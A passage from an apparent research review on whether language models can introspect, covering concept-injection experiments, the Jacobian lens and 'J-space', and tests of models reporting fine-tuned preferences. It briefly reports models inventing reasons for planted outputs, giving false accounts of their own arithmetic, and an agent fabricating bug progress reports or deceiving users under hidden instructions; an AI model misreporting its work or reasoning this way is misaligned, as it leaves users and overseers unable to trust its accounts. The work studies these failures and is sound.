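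A weakened preference for "no" could account for some of the yes answers in Lindsey's experiment, but it can't tell a model where an injection took place. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, tested this. They listed ten words with labels, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the affected word or the answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no text of its own to read and the researchers needed no judge. With the digits 0 to 9 in order as labels, the results were:

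| Model | Names the right position | Says "none" when there is no injection | Names the right position for a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 96.7% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 70.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 93.3% | 0.0% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Shuffling the labels lowered accuracy, but it stayed well above 10%. The researchers also found one or two attention heads in each model that help select the position. When they made these heads attend to a different word, the models most often named that word instead. The heads are therefore part of how a change in the activations determines the word the model writes.

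The researchers chose conditions that favoured success. They used the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials and injected them within the first four layers, so that nearly the whole network remained to process the change. Under less selective conditions, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no ability to detect internal changes among eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered various internal components and asked the models whether their computation had changed. In random pairs of one altered and one unaltered run, the models reported a change more strongly in the altered run 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half, which is equivalent to guessing.

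Yet a simple classifier could tell from the activations whether Ferrara had intervened, with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned to report such changes classified all 200 test runs correctly. The information was present in these models' activations, but ordinary training had not connected it to their answers, as we would expect if the training claim is right.

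### Pushing the concept through the prompt

In Lindsey's design, every injection also puts the network in an unusual state, so a model that detects only that something is odd would do as well as one that detects the intervention itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel separate the two possibilities in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials in which they change only the prompt. In these "gaslight" trials, they tell the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

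Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result when they could report only an injection or nothing. But they also frequently reported an injection in the gaslight trials. The researchers then added a third answer, that somebody had manipulated the text. With three answers available, Llama performed near chance and mostly reported an injection, while Qwen3 mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result and failed the three-way test. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported any intervention.

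The mistakes in the two-way test are partly understandable. An instruction to be obsessed with sushi does change the activations, so a model that has to choose between an injected thought and nothing unusual might reasonably report a thought. The mistakes in the three-way test are harder to justify, because the correct answer was available and the instruction was visible in the prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that a system could monitor its own states well and still not know where they came from. They conclude only that these models do not distinguish, in their reports, between interventions on the activations and irregularity in general.

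Zou and colleagues take their random vectors as evidence against a general anomaly detector, which should respond to any sufficiently large change. They matched the random vectors to the concept vectors in size, but Ferrara points out that two changes of the same size may disrupt a network to very different degrees. A random vector may hardly affect the later layers, while a concept vector points in a direction those layers use. A detector of disruption could therefore respond to the concept vector and not the random one.

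Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel also re-examined experiments that involve no injection. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had shown a model sentences with labels computed from its own activations, and it learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Some labels came from a classifier that picks out ethical violations, as in "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". The model might have predicted these labels by consulting its activations, or by noticing that one label went with bad behaviour. When Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel trained the classifier on randomly shuffled labels, which removed the connection with ethics, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common answer.

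Other labels came from the main directions along which the activations vary. A simple classifier that received only the input's word vectors, before any layer had processed them, predicted these labels at least as well as the model did. A quantity computed from hidden states may therefore be easy to guess from the text, in which case predicting it is not evidence of privileged access. Concept injection avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same.

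### An alarm and a representation of oneself

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that accuracy can't establish introspection in the strong sense, which requires a second-order representation, meaning an internal state that represents something about another internal state, for instance that one's processing is abnormal. They give the example of an engineer who writes a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the residual stream becomes unusually large. If interventions usually enlarge it, the rule will produce accurate and grounded reports without relying on earlier text. Responding to an internal state is not enough, since every layer of a transformer does this when it takes the previous layer's activations as input.

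Better evidence would show that a model's representation of abnormal processing responds to many kinds of abnormality, including kinds that share no simple cue such as size. It would also show that the model uses this representation for other purposes, perhaps to hedge its answers when its processing has gone wrong. Experimenters could then separate the cue from the abnormality by making the residual stream larger without an intervention, or by intervening without making it larger.

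The known circuits don't meet this standard yet. Zou and colleagues argue that theirs does more than translate a change into a label, because a separate group of attention heads controls whether the model reports a position at all. When they reset those heads to their uninjected state, the model mostly answered "none", even though the heads that select the position still carried the right information. This rules out the simplest direct mapping, but a direct mapping with a separate on-off switch would produce the same result. The gates that Macar and colleagues found raise the same doubt. No one has yet proved that any of these reports rests on a second-order representation.

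Testing Sarkar's premise that the run writing an explanation cannot access earlier activations does not require settling this question, however. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the answer changed with the stored activations even though the text was fixed and the injection was over. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, the first token a model wrote identified which position the researchers had altered. Producing one token at a time did not prevent information about these models' internal states from reaching their words. Even if the mechanism is only an alarm, models do use a path from activations to report.

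### From detecting a concept to explaining an answer

Concept injection tests whether a model reports a strong and foreign state, whereas most explanations concern ordinary ones. A mechanism that detects anomalous activations would be little help in explaining how Claude added 36 and 59, because the features for "ends in 6" and "near 92" are expected when a network adds those numbers. Lindsey notes that models never encounter such injections in training, and that their performance may not reflect what they can do in more natural conditions.

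Explaining an answer also requires identifying which active states caused it. Suppose Lindsey had injected "bread" while Claude did the sum, and Claude had correctly reported a thought about bread. That report would not show whether the thought influenced the answer. To explain 95, Claude would have to report how its two main routes combined to produce it, and detection experiments do not test whether it can. The planted reply of "bread" suggests that models may identify causes poorly even when they can read the relevant state, since Opus 4.1 drew on its earlier activations and then invented a reason for them.

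Researchers could test Claude's explanations by combining concept injection with the earlier work on addition. They could ask Claude to explain both its original answer, 95, and the 98 it gave when they suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", then check whether its account of the last digit changes as they would expect from the intervention. If Claude described the same column-by-column method both times, its explanation would not be based on the computation that produced the answer, even if it could reliably detect a planted concept such as bread.

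## Which internal states a model can put into words

A faithful explanation of an answer would mention states that the network formed on its own while computing it, but a model may be able to report only some of these. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic searched Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, for internal states that a model could readily put into words, then tested which tasks depend on them. The results bear on the narrower version of the wiring claim, that information about a computation remains in the network but in a form the network can't express.

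### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues treat a state as verbalizable if strengthening it makes some word more likely, either immediately or later in the text, across many different contexts. They measure this with a Jacobian, which is a table of rates of change. If someone slightly alters the residual stream at layer *ℓ* and position *t*, the final layer's vector shifts at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian gives the size of each shift per unit of change. Averaging over pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts produces one matrix for each layer:

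$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The averaging removes effects that occur only in particular contexts. Suppose strengthening one direction in the activations raises the score of "orange" by 0.3 in a recipe, 0.2 in a novel and 0.1 in a chat about paint. Its average effect is 0.2, so it tends to make the model more likely to produce the word in general. If another direction raises the score by 0.6 in the recipe but lowers it by 0.3 in each of the other texts, its average effect is zero.

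To read an activation *h*, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the network's own last steps:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here norm rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ converts it into scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as at the end of any forward pass. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model write at some point. The logit lens skips the multiplication by $J_\ell$. It works reasonably well in late layers but often gives meaningless fragments in earlier ones.

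### The J-space

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, which Gurnee and colleagues call its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so some mixture of J-lens vectors can reproduce any activation whatever. To pick out a special part of the activations, the researchers therefore limit how many vectors a mixture may contain. If $v_i$ is the J-lens vector of token *i*, the J-space is the set

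$$\left\{\,\sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i \;:\; a_i \ge 0,\; |S| = k \right\}$$

where *S* is any choice of *k* tokens. They usually set *k* to at most 25, which is about how many vectors they found active at once. For a simple picture, imagine five arrows drawn from the centre of a page, with *k* equal to 1. The J-space would consist of five rays, and most points on the page would lie on none of them.

An activation's J-space part is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the remainder is the activation minus that point. The readouts became meaningful about 38% of the way through the network, and from about 92% onwards they mostly showed the next token.

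### What a report depends on

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the readout, and the model answered "Soccer". They then exchanged soccer for rugby inside the network. If *V* holds the two J-lens vectors side by side, the exchange is

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The first step uses the pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ to measure how much of each vector the activation contains. The second step swaps the two amounts with σ and leaves everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

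This result is unsurprising by itself, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the output. To test whether other representations of rugby would work equally well, the researchers built concept vectors with the method from Lindsey's injection experiments and split each into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. But swapping along that part moved the target into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for pure J-lens vectors.

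The researchers scaled all these changes to the same size, so the comparison is between directions, regardless of how strongly each part is normally present. When they repeated the swap along the remainder while holding the relevant J-space contents at their original values, its effect fell to zero, so even the remainder's small influence on the report had passed through the J-space.

The researchers found the same pattern when they told the model that somebody might have implanted a thought and began its reply for it with a claim to have detected one. Without an injection, the model's most likely completion was "elephant", which already ranked high in the readout while the network was processing the question. The default guesses in such experiments, like Qwen's "apple", may therefore sometimes reflect a concept that happens to be active. When the researchers injected the J-lens vector for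 "lightning" into the user's turn, the model named lightning only at the point where the reply called for the concept.

To report an injected concept, the model has to use attention to carry information from the question to the reply. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that copy J-space contents between positions most strongly and accurately. Switching them off cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, whereas switching off random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. Most of the copying heads are in the first half of the layers where the J-space is readable. They can't carry a result that forms in later layers to later positions, because an attention head reads only what has formed by its own layer.

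### Silent steps of reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to a spider, then from a spider to eight. "Spider" appeared in the readout, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

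Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the network first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. If the vector for "spider" simply contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also represented each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over different prompts that imply it. In 90 two-step prompts, swapping the J-space part of this representation changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variance, did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the J-space contents fixed. The states a model can report are thus largely the ones that carry this kind of reasoning. A sincere report of "I thought of a spider" could be both faithful and grounded, although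 the researchers did not ask the model for one.

The results for arithmetic are more mixed. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of Opus 4.5's readout in that order. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70, which is correct for tripling. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently took place outside the J-space and only its result, 21, entered it.

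If Claude adds 36 and 59 in the same way, it could report the sum without being able to report the two routes that produced it. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also link the J-space to Claude's false account of its addition, but they caution that this link is not yet well documented. They compare Claude with people, who can introspect on slow, step-by-step reasoning but often make up accounts of their other mental processes.

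Gurnee and colleagues tested more broadly which tasks need the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a wide band of layers. Performance on two-step reasoning fell to near zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely dropped. On school mathematics problems, performance dropped much less when the model wrote out a chain of thought than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps recorded some of the results that the J-space would otherwise have held.

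### Naming Spanish and writing Spanish

A model can use the same piece of information through the J-space in one task and without it in another. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named its language, followed by various questions or instructions. They swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the positions of the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
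|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway, after a French sentence has been inserted | Yes | Yes |

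Across eight passages, the first four kinds of answer followed the swap in essentially every trial, while the last two hardly changed. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in every task, so its presence didn't show whether the network was using it, and the researchers had to change it to find out.

The swap didn't change the passage, so the network could still have read the language from the passage's positions when it continued the text. But it could have done the same when naming the language, and its answer followed the altered J-space instead. A model in this state would write Spanish but, if asked what language the passage was in, say French.

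### The width of a line

The second case is text with line breaks at a fixed width, as in an old email. To continue it correctly, a model needs some record of how many characters fit on a line. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage with three different tasks.

When the researchers asked the model to continue the text, it broke the lines at about the right column. The readout showed no numbers at any position in the prompt. The researchers then replaced any count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties at every position, and the line breaks did not move.

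When asked for the line's width, the model answered 46. Numbers now appeared in the readout at twenty positions, and the same replacement changed the answer to 65. Finally, when asked for the first letter of the width written as a word, the model correctly answered "F", for forty-six. Numbers appeared at even more positions, although the reply contained none. After the replacement, the model answered "S", which fits any number in the sixties.

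The results were similar across eleven passages. The network evidently has the width available in all three tasks, but a form of it enters the J-space only when the task requires reporting the width or working something out from it. This is encouraging for self-explanation in one respect, since a suitable question can make a previously unreportable state reportable.

### An accurate report about a different copy

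Suppose a user asks the model why it broke a line where it did, and it replies that the lines are 46 characters wide. The number is right, and the reply describes the decision rule well, because the model would have broken the lines elsewhere if they had been wider. But the experiments suggest that the model uses one copy of the count to break the line and a separate copy to answer the question. If the reply added that the model had looked up the number 46 and broken the line there, it would be wrong about the mechanism.

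In normal use the two copies will usually agree, because both presumably come from the same earlier information. They can disagree if the copying goes wrong or if somebody changes only one of them. An experimenter who changed the J-space copy would see the report change too, and might wrongly conclude that the report was grounded in the computation, when it was grounded in a copy that the line break never used. A test for grounding has to change the state that the original task depended on, and then check whether the report changes to match. For the line width, that would mean changing the count outside the J-space and then asking for the width.

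The J-space can also hold content that the rest of the network doesn't share. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine it was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the readout. They also measured whether the activations outside the J-space represented the code as Python, and this measure barely moved, though real Python code moved it a great deal. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly changed the corresponding measure of tense, while the word "past" stayed far down the readout.

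A leading question might have the same effect as the instruction to imagine Python. If a user asks whether a patient's age influenced a diagnosis, the question itself may put "age" into the J-space, and the model could then report that active state even if it had nothing to do with the diagnosis. Nobody has tested this directly, but the experiments give a reason to prefer open questions when asking a model to explain itself.

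### States that stay unspoken

A model can report a state in the J-space, but it may not do so. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then began its reply with the option it had rejected. Right after those words, "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout. Yet the model never switched back to its original choice, and in 88% of cases it argued for the rejected option. Those replies gave reasons for the option but showed no sign of the conflict.

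The lens might help find such omissions. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses it to look for chains of thought that do not match the computation behind them. Researchers would still need to test any mismatch by intervention, because the Spanish passage shows that a word can appear in the readout without affecting the task.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the connection between reportable states and silent reasoning to change a model's behaviour. In what they call counterfactual reflection training, they interrupted about ten thousand partly completed tasks, each with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with a reflection based on ethical principles. They trained the model only on the reflections, not on how it carried out the tasks.

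After reflection training, the model behaved more honestly in tests where nobody interrupted it or asked it to reflect. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on progress reports about a software bug that the agent had fabricated, and from 0.38 to 0.05 in role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. When the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "ethical" and "honest", the scores rose to 0.22 on the progress reports and 0.23 in the role-plays. The same removal left the original model's score at 0.25 on the progress reports but raised it from 0.38 to 0.48 in the role-plays, so part of the trained model's rise in the role-plays may be unrelated to the reflection training.

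Training a model to give a particular account of its principles can change how it behaves. An account that was false when training began might become true because the model's behaviour changed to match it. The account would then be more faithful, even though the model had gained no better access to its own states.

### A model trained only to predict text

All these experiments used post-trained assistants. To find out where the J-space comes from, Gurnee and colleagues compared a post-trained model with its base model, which had only been through pretraining. The base model already had a J-space with meaningful contents. The researchers told both models not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence. Both copied the same text, but "Golden" appeared in the base model's readout and "bridge" in the post-trained model's.

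Post-training changed whose concerns the J-space contained. In one prompt, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said the pain was gone. While the post-trained model was processing that sentence, its readout included "unsafe" and "dangerous". The base model's readout included "pain", "now" and "feels", even when the dose was changed to a safe 1,000 mg. In a separate set of prompts about bereavement, both models wrote sympathetic replies, but the base model mostly formed the relevant concepts only once the reply began.

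The finished model also showed possible signs of monitoring itself. When it was told to suppress a thought, words beginning with "fail" appeared in its readout in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, against 17% and 30% for the base model. Neither appeared when it was told to think about the concept. These words might represent the failed suppression, which would make them candidates for the second-order representations that the injection experiments could not establish. But Gurnee and colleagues point out that the instruction to suppress a thought could have produced the words by itself.

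The base model had reportable internal states although it was trained only to predict the next token. This counts against the strongest form of the training claim, that the next-token objective rules such states out. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the objective might favour them, because a language model can act only by producing tokens and it is therefore convenient to store intermediate results in a format close to words, which many parts of the network can then use. Reportable states may therefore be a by-product of efficient prediction, arising without any reward for self-explanation.

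The comparison is limited because its readouts show only what the base model's activations contain, whereas the swaps that demonstrated a causal role were done on finished models. A model with reportable states also won't necessarily report them accurately when asked. Pretraining may supply the format and later training may teach the model to use it for reports, which would fit the link that Macar and colleagues found between post-training and the detection of planted concepts. Researchers don't yet know when the format first appears. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* has since provided lenses that would let them follow an open model from one stage to the next.

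### Replications and criticism

Anthropic invited three outside commentaries. One of them, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda concludes that the method is clearly finding something significant, whether or not it resembles a global workspace. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Nanda also warns against reading too much into explanations devised after the results are known.

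In another invited commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues distinguish between a set of reportable states and a unified system that handles them. They find strong evidence for the set and suggestive evidence for the system. The lens selects states that influence later words, so it isn't surprising if these states have wide effects, and each state could produce them through its own mechanism.

A model could explain itself even if its reportable states shared no mechanism, since one state can be reportable whatever happens to the others. But without a shared mechanism, results for one subject might not carry over to another. The swap experiments by Gurnee and colleagues show some sign of this. When they swapped one country for another in questions about capitals, languages and similar topics, the answer changed as expected in 42 of 48 trials. When they swapped number words in questions about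 numbers, the answer changed as expected in none of 48 trials.

One attempt to replicate the results failed. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Fitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. Gurnee and colleagues also found their lens worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token, which it is not designed to do. But the post reports that it also did worse on a second measure, where the theory predicts it should do better. The small number of texts probably doesn't explain the failure, since ten were enough for the lens to outperform competing methods on Sonnet 4.5. Small models may lack a comparable J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know how it depends on size.

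*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues that, because the lens averages over positions, it favours features that change slowly and have consistent effects on the output, and confirms this on several open models. The lens would tend to miss a state that matters for only one token or whose effect depends heavily on context. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the strongest effects in the average are those on nearby tokens and those that involve a few particular positions. A readout can therefore mix words the model is about to write with concepts it is using for something else.

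### What the lens cannot show

The lens has one vector per token, so it can show only concepts that have a single-token name. In one test, blackmail showed up as "black" and photosynthesis as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built another lens for words of more than one token, using activations recorded just before the model would write them, and it identified both words correctly. But it needs a list of words in advance and sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. An idea such as "the total is somewhere near 92" has no single-token name, so Claude might be able to report it even if it didn't appear in a readout.

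A readout is also an unordered list. It may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing that the network used the first two to find the third. An explanation consists largely of such connections. The researchers could establish them only by swapping one concept and observing what happened to the others, and they have not shown that a model can report the connections as well as the concepts.

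In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise. Either these layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or they hold such content in a form the lens can't read. The distinction matters for explanations of quick, practised computations, some of which may finish before the readable layers begin.

Gurnee and colleagues also do not know what causes a state to enter the J-space. A question about line width brought the count into the J-space, but they cannot predict which computations will use it or which questions will bring a computation's contents into it. Asking Claude how it added 36 and 59 might bring in the rough total and the last digit, or only "carry" and "column", the words people use to explain a sum.

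## Reporting preferences learned in training

The J-space holds states that form while a model reads a prompt. But users also ask about lasting tendencies, such as which features of a hotel most affect a model's recommendations, and training stores these in the weights. No layer can look up the weights and describe them, but the weights behind a choice might still shape what the model writes about it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025) tested this with preferences that nobody could guess.

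### Hidden weights and a fresh conversation

*Can LLMs Introspect?* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose between two products on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each kind of product had five attributes, and each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute. These weights determined which product the character would prefer. The training set had 5,000 choices for each character and included the products and the preferred option, A or B, but not the weights.

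Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same design with other models, and one of their characters is Prometheus choosing a hotel. The value of hotel *x* to Prometheus is

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the weight of attribute *i* and the fraction rescales the attribute to run from 0 to 1. The numbers in this table are hypothetical:

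| Attribute | Hidden weight | Hotel A | Hotel B | Weight the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | 60 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Room size | −80 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −40 |
| Guest rating | 40 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −30 |
| Noise | 100 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 70 |
| Age of the building | −20 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −20 |

Hotel A is worth 20 and hotel B is worth 44, so the correct answer in training is B. Most people would choose A, which is closer, larger, better rated, quieter and newer. A model that relied on common sense would get both the choice and the report wrong.

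After training, the researchers start a new conversation, show the model two hotels and ask how heavily it weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. The conversation contains none of the model's earlier choices, so the model can't infer the weights from them.

To score the report, the researchers first need the weights that the model really uses, which may differ from the ones they tried to teach it. They estimate these from its choices with a logistic regression, which finds the five numbers $\beta_i$ that best fit

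$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\beta_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the rescaled difference between the two hotels on attribute *i*. Atkinson and colleagues then rescale the results so that the largest is 100 in size. If $\hat p$ stands for these estimated weights and $\tilde p$ for the reported ones, the score is their correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat p_i - \bar{\hat p})(\tilde p_i - \bar{\tilde p})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat p_i - \bar{\hat p})^2 \,\sum_i (\tilde p_i - \bar{\tilde p})^2}}$$

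The bars mark averages. Suppose the model's choices match the hidden weights in the table exactly. Those weights average 20 and the reported ones average 0, so the top of the fraction is 10,600, the bottom is about 12,806, and *r* is 0.83. A report can therefore score 0.83 and still give the guest rating the wrong sign, as this one does. Halving every reported number would not change the score, because *r* ignores scale. A common-sense report that favoured a central, quiet, well-rated hotel with large rooms, say −60, 50, 90, −60 and −20, would score −0.50. Over many characters with random weights, such guesses should average about zero.

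### What GPT-4o could report

The choices of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini followed the hidden weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. Their reports matched the weights they used less closely, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. When the researchers asked versions without this fine-tuning the same question, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so background knowledge does not explain the result. Plunkett and colleagues later found similar results when they left out the characters and had the model choose for itself.

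The information in these reports can still be obtained without asking the model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* calls this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but points out that an observer who is allowed to sample the model's choices can estimate the weights from them, as the researchers did. Asking the model doesn't clearly take less computation, either. Atkinson and colleagues estimate each character's weights from 16 choices of one token each, but average 24 reports to get the model's own account.

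In a second round of fine-tuning, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models examples of correct reports for half of the characters. The correlation for the other half rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation observed for people in comparable tasks is about 0.80. Reports also improved for 100 new characters whose preferences the models had not been taught, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This gain is harder to interpret because the preference weights were no longer random. If a model's guesses about which cereal a character would like are similar to most people's, common sense could produce both the choice and the report.

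### Choosing well before reporting well

Atkinson and colleagues moved the experiment to open models so that they could examine the network. They used the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and trained only low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a model's frozen weight matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here *W* is the original matrix, α sets the strength of the addition, and *B* and *A* are thin matrices whose shared dimension *r*, the rank, was 8. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, the adapter has 80,000 trainable numbers, compared with 25 million in *W*.

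Atkinson and colleagues use "decision performance" for the correlation between a model's choices and the hidden weights, and "faithfulness" for the correlation between its choices and its reports. Between checkpoints 1000 and 3000 of the training run for Qwen3-32B, decision performance rose from 0.82 to 0.92. Faithfulness rose from about 0.25 to 0.83, even though none of the training examples contained a report.

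Most of the models were moderately faithful before fine-tuning, probably because both their choices and their reports followed common sense. Training them on random preferences eliminated this faithfulness. In the comparison across sizes, every model learned to choose well according to the new preferences, but only the 32-billion-parameter model began to regain its faithfulness.

The objective scored only the letter A or B, so faithful reports can emerge from training without being rewarded. It is less clear how often this happens. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 training configurations for Qwen3-32B and chose the one with the best average of decision performance and faithfulness, so they selected partly for the result they were studying. They also sampled 15 configurations for Google's Gemma 4. Some runs of the 31-billion-parameter version scored at least 0.9 on decision performance and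 at least 0.8 on faithfulness. All the other runs that learned to choose well scored 0.3 or less on faithfulness. In Gemma, faithfulness either rose together with decision performance or stayed low, so the delay seen in Qwen does not occur in every model.

### Where the preferences sit

Atkinson and colleagues located the preferences in Qwen3-32B by switching off its adapters in the first layer, then in the first two, and so on through all 64 layers. They also worked backwards from the last layer. In each case, they noted the layer at which the score had moved halfway from its starting value to its final value. This halfway point came five or six layers earlier at the faithful checkpoint than at the unfaithful one. They infer that the preferences had shifted to earlier layers, where the model's existing mechanisms for putting information into words could use them.

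If that is right, forcing a model to store preferences in its early layers should make it more faithful. They tested this on Qwen3-14B, which could not report its preferences after training on all 40 layers. When they trained adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more faithful, and it still chose well. The smaller adapter alone might have caused the improvement, so they also froze the early layers and trained the later ones. Faithfulness was about zero with the first 20 or more layers frozen, and negative with the first 5, 10 or 15 frozen.

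Full training of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also produced negative scores, although both models chose well. A negative score is stranger than a score of zero, because it means that information about the preference reaches the report but with the wrong sign. For example, a model that favours noisy hotels tends to report that it dislikes noise. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they speculate that these models hold only a late, unfaithful version of the preferences, while the 14-billion-parameter model may also hold an early version.

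Depth could matter so much because a transformer layer can use only what lower layers have produced. Suppose the model turns a preference into a number mostly around layer 38. A preference that enters at layer 49 can still affect the choice between A and B, but it comes too late for the earlier layers to turn it into a number. The two checkpoints of Qwen3-32B have the same architecture, so the architecture did not determine whether the reports were faithful. Training determined where the knowledge was located, which mattered because of the architecture. A failure to report can therefore look like a limit of the architecture even though different training would remove it.

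Writing out its reasoning should help a model report information that becomes available only in its late layers, since each written token enters at the first layer. When Atkinson and colleagues let the checkpoints reason in text before answering, faithfulness stayed comparatively high throughout training. The result comes from a single run, and the models might, for example, have used the text to make a few choices for Prometheus and infer the weights from them.

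Depth also matters in tasks unrelated to self-reports. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer transformer on made-up facts, some of which it had to chain together. It could learn that A leads to B and that B leads to C, yet fail to get from A to C if the second fact had appeared in training only on its own. The lower layers found B correctly, but for such facts the upper layers had learned only to turn a finished answer into output. Chaining improved substantially when the researchers trained the upper layers further on the same single facts, now supplied as internal vectors.

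In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 64 layers, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. It was right 89.6% of the time when they added the vector at the first layer and 37.7% when they added it six layers later, compared with 11.1% for guessing. They scaled the vector to the typical size of the activations at each layer, but it may still have affected the network differently at the two layers. This was a base model, so it had learned to give such reports without post-training.

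### One store of preferences or two

An accurate report about Prometheus need not depend on how the model chooses hotels. Fine-tuning might install a habit of choosing noisy hotels and, separately, a stored statement that noise matters to Prometheus. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this causal bypassing, because training causes the correct report without the habit playing any part. Plunkett and colleagues call the stored statement "cached self-knowledge" and accept that their results do not rule it out. If someone later changed only the habit, the report would stay the same and become false. The model that kept one count of a line's width for breaking lines and another for answering questions also used separate information for its behavior and its reports.

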